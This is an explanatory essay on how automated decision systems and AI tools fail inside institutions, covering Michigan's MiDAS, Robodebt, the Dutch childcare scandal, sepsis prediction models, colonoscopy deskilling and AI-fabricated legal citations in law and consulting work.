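In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. The program looked for discrepancies in what claimants and employers had reported. It could then find fraud and impose a penalty without any employee reading the file. It also reviewed claims from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology.

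Many of the discrepancies came from averaging. When employers reported wages by the quarter, the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefit in February would seem to have been earning in February. Some discrepancies came from averaging by claimants. Northern Express describes a woman who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the program classed the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

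Accused people had 30 days to object. After that, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages and tax refunds, Michigan Public (2016) reported. The state's auditor general found that many of the accused had never received a notice. Meanwhile, officials were praising MiDAS for saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). Only the agency could see all the fraud findings together. In August 2015 it stopped letting the computer decide alone, and in 2016 it began a systematic review of the old findings.

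*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final results, which cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The state reversed about 44,000 findings in all and began refunding $20.8 million. It also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from an earlier, partial review, which covered 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversals in the final review, people had received money they were not entitled to but had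 not meant to deceive anyone.

### What the investigators added

The error rate was nearly 50% lower for fraud findings that involved an investigator, but the investigators may not account for the whole difference. The state did not assign cases to them at random, and the program may have sent them the cases with better evidence of fraud. The count also covers only findings of fraud, so it leaves out cases in which an investigator cleared the claimant.

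Because of this second gap, the published 44% is consistent with either careful review or nearly useless review. Suppose the program sends investigators 100 suspected frauds, of which 85 are false, and the investigators confirm all 15 real ones. If 44% of their findings are wrong, they must have confirmed about 12 false accusations and rejected the other 73, or 86%. If only 50 of the 100 are false, and the investigators again confirm all the real ones, the same 44% means they confirmed about 39 false accusations and rejected only 11, or roughly one in five.

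An investigator's involvement did not guarantee a correct finding, because the state reversed nearly 10,000 fraud findings in which staff had some involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on these cases, gives the likely reason. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a quarter's wages. Averaging was the agency's own method, so an investigator who followed it would reach the same wrong answer as the program. In another 15%, the agency reversed the finding after getting new information from the claimant, which an investigator might have done the first time.

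Some of the reversed accusations may still have been true. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not.

### How Robodebt created a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the welfare agency Centrelink, which set benefits according to what a person earned each fortnight. The department compared those earnings with the annual pay reports that employers sent to the tax office. Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, describes this process in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most suspicious. In 2015 the department set out to pursue every discrepancy, including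 those from earlier years, and expected to open 783,000 reviews in 2016–17 alone.

It could handle so many because it stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers and instead asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy online. If the recipient did not reply, or left gaps, the system divided the income the employer had reported evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. Staff had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

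An example with invented, simplified figures shows what this did. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the other half. Her employer has mistakenly reported the job as lasting all year. Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which is $1,000 a fortnight when averaged over all 26 fortnights.

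| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | Not claimed | $50 |

The averaged income exceeds $100 by $900, and $500 minus half of that excess is $50. The system therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights. A 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, brings the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

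The sums were correct, including the annual income. If the employer had given the right dates, averaging would have put all the money in the right half of the year, but the weekly figures would still have been wrong for someone whose shifts varied. According to ANU Reporter, almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income. Averaging sometimes worked in a person's favour, as Glenn noted, but it was unsafe as proof of a debt.

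One person who complained to the Ombudsman, whom Glenn calls Ms C, had studied and worked for several employers in 2013. The system told her she owed $4,386.09. One of her employers had closed and another had archived its records. A debt collector demanded the full amount before staff reassessed her case by hand and reduced the debt to $507.55.

Staff had applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies from July 2015, before the online system was ready. The government later set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Its findings, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, show that if the full scheme had matched its pilot, 60% of the planned reviews would have produced debts that were probably inaccurate. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker warned that officers were "not allowed to check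 the results of the automated system" against evidence that people had already supplied. The official reply was that the worker's claims were incorrect.

Senior managers judged the scheme by how many reviews the department completed and how much it expected to save. Their briefings to the minister in 2016 left out the staff's concerns. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It kept averaging until November 2019, almost three years after heavy public criticism began. According to Reuters (2025), the inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

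### The Dutch childcare allowance

Dutch parents can claim an allowance from the tax authority towards the cost of childcare. A parliamentary inquiry into how the authority pursued suspected fraud published its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), in December 2020. It examined three practices:

- Under the "all or nothing" approach, an error could cost a family its whole allowance.
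- Under the "80/20" approach, officials acted against whole groups of parents and accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding ones.
- Parents whom officials judged guilty of malice or gross negligence could not arrange to repay in instalments.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the allowance covers €8,000, but the parents can prove only €1,700 of their own €2,000 share. They have documented 97% of the cost, so they would repay 3% of the allowance, or €240, under a proportionate rule, compared with the full €8,000 under the all-or-nothing rule.

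From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk-classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to contain an error and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for checking. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the model counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the official received no explanation of the score. Without an explanation, the official could not tell whether a score rested on a bad reason, such as nationality, and so could not correct for it.

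It is unclear how much of the harm the model caused. The parliamentary inquiry did not cover risk profiles, and officials also selected groups of parents without using the model. The model could flag an innocent family for scrutiny, but the all-or-nothing rule made that scrutiny ruinous. Better predictions would have spared some families but would not have changed the penalty for a missing receipt.

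DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that officials labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters. The authority ordered parents to repay tens of thousands of euros, and hundreds of children were taken from their homes as a result, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was "blind to the people"* (2024).

In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry, which set the policy, warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. The finance ministry administered the allowance, and the two ministries shared information poorly. When the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, officials regarded it as an isolated case that they had already resolved. The all-or-nothing approach lasted until October 2019, when the Council of State,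 the highest administrative court, ruled against it. Even the inquiry struggled to reconstruct what ministers had known.

### Where the warnings went

In all three places, the agency left it to citizens to disprove its claim. This saved work but left the agency with less information about its own mistakes, because an agency that treats silence as agreement will not hear from people who never got the letter or could not find an old payslip. The Australian department recorded complaints from fewer than 1% of the people who received letters. Among recipients who made contact, about 20% turned out to owe nothing, the same share as under the old manual process. Both numbers looked reassuring, but the department could not tell from them how many of the people who stayed silent owed nothing.

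Appeals should have filled this gap. In Michigan, people appealed 4,955 of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period, or about 7%. The auditor general found that only 8% of the computer's findings were upheld on appeal, according to Associated Press (2017). People who appeal may have stronger cases than people who do not, but a success rate this high should prompt an agency to examine the rule. A judge who overturned a finding helped one claimant, while the program kept applying the same rule to everybody else.

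Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can replace an official's decision with its own, began questioning averaging in 2016. The department neither changed the rule nor appealed. An appeal would have taken the dispute to a second tier, where rulings were public. The Royal Commission found that losing without appealing shielded the government from bad publicity, The Canberra Times reported. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily (2023). She said that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. Someone needed to pick out the few that undermined the rule, but the commission found that neither of the two departments involved had a system for doing so.

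Dutch appeals failed in another way. For years the courts upheld a reading of the law that the inquiry concluded was harsher than the law required. Officials could then defend the practice by pointing out that judges had approved it.

There were legal doubts about Robodebt before it began. Bill Shorten, who became minister for government services after a change of government, told parliament that the initial legal advice had found the scheme inconsistent with the legislation (Australian Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Yet the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention income averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services concealed its 2014 legal advice from him. His report accepted that the debts were accurate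 "based on the information which is available" to the department. In April 2019 he was still welcoming "significant progress" on his office's recommendations, which concerned the system's fairness and ease of use (Commonwealth Ombudsman 2019).

This concealment was deliberate, unlike the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. The Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". Two years later the Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the legal problem hidden.

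### Bad decisions, badly combined warnings

These cases are weak evidence that sound human-AI pairs can add up to a failing organisation. Most of the MiDAS findings were made without an investigator, and those made with one were wrong too often to call the pairs sound. Robodebt's calculation was wrong for many individuals from the start. The department could have prevented most of the harm by claiming a debt only when it had evidence of fortnightly pay, without changing how its branches worked together. A proportionate repayment rule would have done much the same for Dutch parents.

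Robodebt's managers judged it by the number of reviews, the savings, and whether the system followed its own rules. It looked sound on all three measures, but none of them tested whether each person owed the money, so the results do not make the individual decisions acceptable.

The cases are better evidence that institutions fail to put warnings together. By early 2017, one group of Australian officials had the pilot's results and another had the legal advice. The appeals branch was receiving the tribunal's rulings, frontline staff knew about wrong debts, and the Ombudsman had many complaints. Any of these was a reason to review the scheme, and together they made an innocent explanation unlikely. But sharing documents more widely would not have solved the whole problem, because some officials knew enough to act and chose not to. According to the Royal Commission, the department's chief counsel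 did not press for independent legal advice because she knew the executives did not want it.

The Dutch case comes closer to a failure caused by how the parts combined. Parliament passed a law without a hardship clause, officials applied it in bulk, and the courts upheld their decisions. Each could regard another as the safeguard, much as the two groups in the claims office did with the unread invoice. The parliamentary inquiry blamed the "cumulative effect" of their shortcomings, but it also found that each institution had done its own job badly, so the parts were not sound here either.

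### Compensation and reform by 2026

By 2021, Michigan required staff to review every accusation of fraud, Bridge Michigan reported, but a lawyer there was still hearing every day from people with similar problems. Requiring human involvement was a limited remedy, because the state had reversed 44% of the findings that involved an investigator. The state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

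The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 and pledged at least €30,000 to each affected family. Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation three years later, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). By June 2026, a newspaper investigation had found that the finance ministry had also compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, as reported in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At the pledged minimum, those payments would total €600 million.

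In Australia, the 2021 settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. A second settlement followed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. A judge approved it in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). It includes A$475 million for about 125,000 people and brings the total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for payment.

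The Australian Government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, some of them only in principle. One was to consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions. Others called for a system to alert senior officials to important tribunal rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) checked how four agencies were learning from the tribunal and found that only two had an agency-wide approach, and that Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, was not one of them. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on another method of spreading income across fortnights, which the Department of Social Services was using to recalculate old debts. In October the department announced that it would review those debts under its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's.

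## Clinical prediction tools and what a test of one clinician leaves out

We can't tell from Michigan's records how much its investigators added to the computer's fraud findings, because the program and the investigators never judged the same cases separately. Researchers who study AI in medicine often make this comparison, using a fixed set of cases with known outcomes, such as old scans or patient records. The AI judges the cases alone, some people judge them unaided, and others judge them with the AI's output.

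### The person, the AI and the pair

The three scores answer two questions: whether the AI improves the person's work, and whether the pair beats whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first effect augmentation and the second synergy. They describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with these results for two of them:

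| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people with both tasks, but people made the AI's results worse on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are weak at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the AI.

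Their meta-analysis pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted people. But pairs did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, with a g of −0.23. The pair beat both when the person was stronger (0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

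Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set, and find the same pattern. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35). The confidence intervals of the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the results are not evidence that pairs have got worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so most could not have shown whether the person was adding anything.

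An employer who compares assisted staff with unassisted staff will therefore usually see an improvement. But as models get better, AI will outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks a human check has tended to lower the average score. An employer may still want the check for legal reasons, or to catch rare errors that barely affect the average.

Nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave one person a whole decision to make with the AI's advice. Only three assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, whereas a hospital divides up almost all its work. The 2026 analysis found larger gains where people and AI did divide the labour, but that result is exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues also say their estimates do not establish what happens to people's skills over time or to an organisation's performance.

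### Nurses with a misleading prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how human-AI pairs perform when the AI is wrong. As they explain in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They worked in four conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction of the patient's percentage chance of needing emergency attention, with AI annotations on the relevant data, or with both. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Performing well meant giving high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

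Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These are percentages of the difference in concern between emergency and non-emergency patients when participants had no AI. The most misleading predictions therefore moved nurses' concern in the wrong direction by about as much as that entire difference.

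Nurses handled some of these cases easily on their own. The annotations pointed to data that did not support the prediction and might have warned the nurses, but had little effect. Rayo told the university that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

An average over cases can hide the harm done by bad predictions. Suppose a good prediction brings a gain of 60% and a bad one a loss of 108%, roughly the middle of each range. If one prediction in ten is bad, the average is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or a gain of about 43%. The average would stay positive until more than a third of the predictions were bad. It also depends on how many misleading cases the tester included. Morey and his colleagues therefore recommend reporting the pair's performance separately for cases where the AI does well, poorly and in between.

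The participants were mostly undergraduates looking at records on a screen, so the size of the loss may not carry over to experienced nurses at the bedside. The experiment also tested one person at a time, whereas a nurse on a ward who doubts a prediction can ask a colleague. A second opinion ought to help, but it will help less than it seems to if the colleague looks at the same red bar, because the two will tend to make the same errors.

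### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. They already used Epic's records system, which presumably made the model easy to switch on. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

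Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, gives its discrimination as 0.63. This means that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

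The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged about 22 of them, along with about 159 patients who did not have sepsis. Only about five of the 22 had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

Epic had reported a discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards partly reflects the doctor's own opinion. As at Michigan, discrimination was below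 Epic's range in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pooled three studies and arrived at 0.65, although results varied a great deal between hospitals.

So far this is a case of a weak part. A more accurate model would have caught more of those patients without any change to how the wards worked together. The number of alerts is a different kind of problem, because it depends on everyone in the building. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 patient:

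| Across 24 hospitals | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert that day | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker. Daily alerts at the average hospital rose from about 40 to 57 despite a third fewer patients, while staff were coping with a new disease. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the extra alerts were correct, but they point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff. A test of one nurse with one patient's score would have given the same result in February as in April.

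This is an emergent property of the hospital, but the study did not link it to patient harm, so it does not count as an organisational failure. The pause was the organisation's defence, and it worked because nurses complained and someone had the authority to act.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same health systems. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version,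 but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

The better model still produced many alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The results look much better when each patient is counted once over the whole stay, because between one in eight and one in four patients with an alert went on to develop sepsis. Epic could fairly quote that second figure even though nurses would have good reason to complain about the number of alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

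Alerts may still be worth having. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that across 18 studies the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. The studies covered many different systems, though, and the 2026 test of Epic's new version was not designed to measure deaths.

### How nurses made Sepsis Watch usable

Duke University Hospital, in North Carolina, built its own sepsis model and considered staff workload from the start. Earlier automatic alerts there had worn out staff without improving patients' outcomes. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how the hospital therefore decided not to send alerts to the emergency doctors. The system, Sepsis Watch, went live in November 2018. It showed every emergency patient as a coloured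 card on a tablet held by a nurse from the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. For each high-risk patient, the nurse read the chart and telephoned the emergency doctor in charge, who decided whether to treat.

The hospital had planned the telephone call, but the nurses had to work out how to make it work. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses had begun to group patients from one part of the department into a single call, and they avoided ringing just before a shift change. They asked whether it was a good time, and mentioned something from the chart to show that they had read it. Some doctors at first feared that a call would expose them to a lawsuit if they decided not to treat. The nurses also had to answer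 questions about why the model had flagged a patient, although they could not know the reason.

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this repair work because the new system had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses restored them. They add that such work is often hidden and undervalued. The nurses' work closely resembles the articulation work that Gasser found in computerised offices. One doctor compared the nurse to "an air traffic controller in an airport", collecting information and passing it to the right people. Doctors said they tended to ignore automatic alerts, but a call got their attention.

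Doctors found the calls disruptive, especially when they already suspected sepsis, and then had to find the patient's nurse and junior doctor to pass the message on. A doctor in the middle of a resuscitation might be out of reach for an hour or two. Nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the chart before calling, although the model predicted well within the first hour of a patient's arrival. Duke later dropped the compulsory call for cases where doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun to treat it.

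A test of one nurse and one patient would be a poor measure of this work. Saving up calls would count against the nurse because it delays the news about the first patient, but it may be why the doctor still answers the phone. The interviews show that the same prediction can be useful or useless depending on who receives it and what else that person is doing. They do not establish that the calls saved lives, and four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop the system.

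### Colonoscopy without the tool

Most tests of a pair are short, so they cannot show whether using the tool changes the person. The best-known evidence that it might comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark suspicious growths on the live picture. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

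In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The centres still did some examinations without it, and the researchers looked only at those. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

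The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The later group may have been less likely to have adenomas, particularly if doctors used the AI for the patients who worried them most. A seasonal or other trend could also have contributed, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over years. Doctors' attention may also have changed, since a doctor used to a machine marking the screen may search it less thoroughly.

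A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using the AI. The trial measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the start. Among experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

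Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations in months when they were also using the AI, while the Norwegians had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may have lost nothing because they had never relied on the tool, which did not improve their results. The trial included many patients but few doctors, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI later did better independent work, though the study included only six doctors. The evidence that AI erodes skill in colonoscopy is therefore suggestive but weak.

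If such a loss occurs, the pair's score will barely change. Suppose a doctor finds 80% of growths alone, the AI finds 90%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. If the doctor's own rate falls to 60%, they miss 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. A manager who watches the pair's score sees it fall from 98% to 96%, which could easily be chance. When the AI is not working, however, the doctor misses 40% of growths instead of 20%.

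Bainbridge's point about the operator and the equally unpractised supervisor applies here. If the whole department has used the same tool for years, an outage leaves everyone without it, and a doctor who asks a colleague for help may find the colleague just as out of practice. The department lacks a fallback because all its doctors are affected at once.

### What researchers have measured beyond the single case

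These studies cover some of what a test of one clinician leaves out, but very unevenly:

| Left out of the usual test | What the clinical studies measured | What they did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Total alert load | Alerts per day at 24 hospitals, and alerts per sepsis case at four health systems | The time staff spent on alerts, or the care they postponed |
| Hand-offs | Clinicians' accounts of telephone calls at Duke | How many messages arrived late or went astray |
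| Change over time | Unassisted detection over months in Poland and years in Norway | Skills after a decade of use, or in doctors who have never worked without AI |
| Shared outages | The share of time that Sepsis Watch was running | What happened to patients while it was down |
| Work shifted to others | Nurses' and doctors' descriptions of extra work | The hours it took, and from which other patients |

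The outage figure is the least informative. Sendak and colleagues report that Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time during its six-month pilot, which leaves about 29 hours of downtime. The figure cannot show whether the emergency department noticed it.

The evidence is not yet any better for newer AI systems, which can carry out several steps of a task themselves. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review from November 2026, found 13 reports that met its criteria, and only two evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. None showed that the system reduced a nurse's workload over a complete episode of care, including the time spent supervising it.

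Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. For example, a hospital's logs already contain the number of alerts per nurse per shift. Clinicians' skill and the effects of outages are harder to measure, because the direct way to measure both is to switch the tool off on purpose, and any resulting decline in care would affect the patients treated on those days.

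## AI assistants in offices since 2022

Since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, office workers have been able to start using an AI assistant without asking anyone. Their employer may therefore not know about it, whereas a hospital knows when it has installed a sepsis model. The colleagues who receive the work may not know that AI was involved either. Language models write fluently even when what they write is false, so an invented legal reference looks like a real one until somebody tries to look it up.

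A mistake in AI-drafted work can spread through an office. Someone drafts notes with AI and sends them on without saying so. The next person takes the neat references as a sign of careful research and builds a document on the notes. A manager reads that document for its argument, and other documents then cite it. Offices rarely record who assumed what, but in an insurance dispute in California, those involved gave sworn statements about their assumptions.

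### Two law firms and one outline

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a policyholder accused her insurer of handling a claim in bad faith. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, jointly represented her. By April 2025 the sides were arguing over whether State Farm could withhold its internal claims notes. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, asked each side for a short brief. The file from the federal court for the Central District of California, C.D. Cal. (2025), contains Wilner's order and the lawyers' explanations.

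A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline of the argument, complete with case citations, and emailed it to K&L Gates. An associate there turned it into a brief, and a partner commented on the draft. All three left the outline's citations to somebody else:

| | What they checked | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis George lawyer who sent the outline | None of its citations | Whoever drafted the brief would check them |
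| K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief | The cases he had found himself | Ellis George had already checked the outline's cases |
| K&L Gates partner who commented on the draft | The scope of the request and its factual examples | Somebody would check the citations before filing |

Ellis George then finalised and filed the brief. As far as Wilner could establish, nobody at either firm had checked the AI's research. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

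Wilner found the argument persuasive, went to read the cases and could not find two of the passages cited. He emailed the lawyers at about four in the afternoon. By six they had sent a new version that corrected those two references but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The partner believed that only the two references were wrong, and that trouble with the filing system had probably caused the mistakes. The covering email said only that the two references had been "inadvertently included". Wilner learned about the AI after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

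In May Wilner ruled that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith". He struck out the briefs, refused the client's request for State Farm's documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his own fees and $5,000 went towards the insurer's legal costs. The client did not have to pay any of this. He did not punish any individual lawyer, because he considered it "a collective debacle". He added that he had nearly put the invented cases into a judicial order, where other lawyers might have relied on them.

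The first pair in this chain, the Ellis George lawyer and his AI tools, did unacceptable work. The lawyer could have prevented the error by looking up his own citations, so this is not a case of sound pairs adding up to a failure. But the handover made the error harder to catch, because the associate, who was careful with the cases he found himself, did not know that AI had written the lawyer's outline and did not ask. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using generative AI tools without training, but that rule covered the firm's own software, and the false citations arrived in an email from a trusted colleague.

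Adding reviewers may not help if each relies on the others. Suppose a reviewer who thinks nobody else will check a given reference looks it up half the time, but only one time in ten if they think others will. The chance that somebody checks the reference is then 50% with one reviewer, but only about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) with four. These numbers are invented, but the three lawyers in the table behaved much like the four reviewers.

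### Reports that other people rely on

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a computer system used to enforce jobseekers' obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August a journalist who had been contacted by a welfare academic told the department about false references in the report, according to letters in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*. The report cited two books that the supposed author said she had never written, and gave the wrong title for a real article. Its summary of a Robodebt court case also contained errors.

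The department had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and it accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. It had not told the client about this use, contrary to its own policy. According to the department, Deloitte's staff apologised for the bad references without mentioning AI, and the explanation appeared only in a letter to a different department.

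CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the head of the Australian firm accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte still stands by its findings and recommendations, and it may be right, because an analysis of computer code does not depend on the footnotes. But the department had paid for independent assurance, and after August it could not easily tell which parts of the report anyone had checked. Looking up the books would have prevented this, so it is mainly a case of poor work that got past review.

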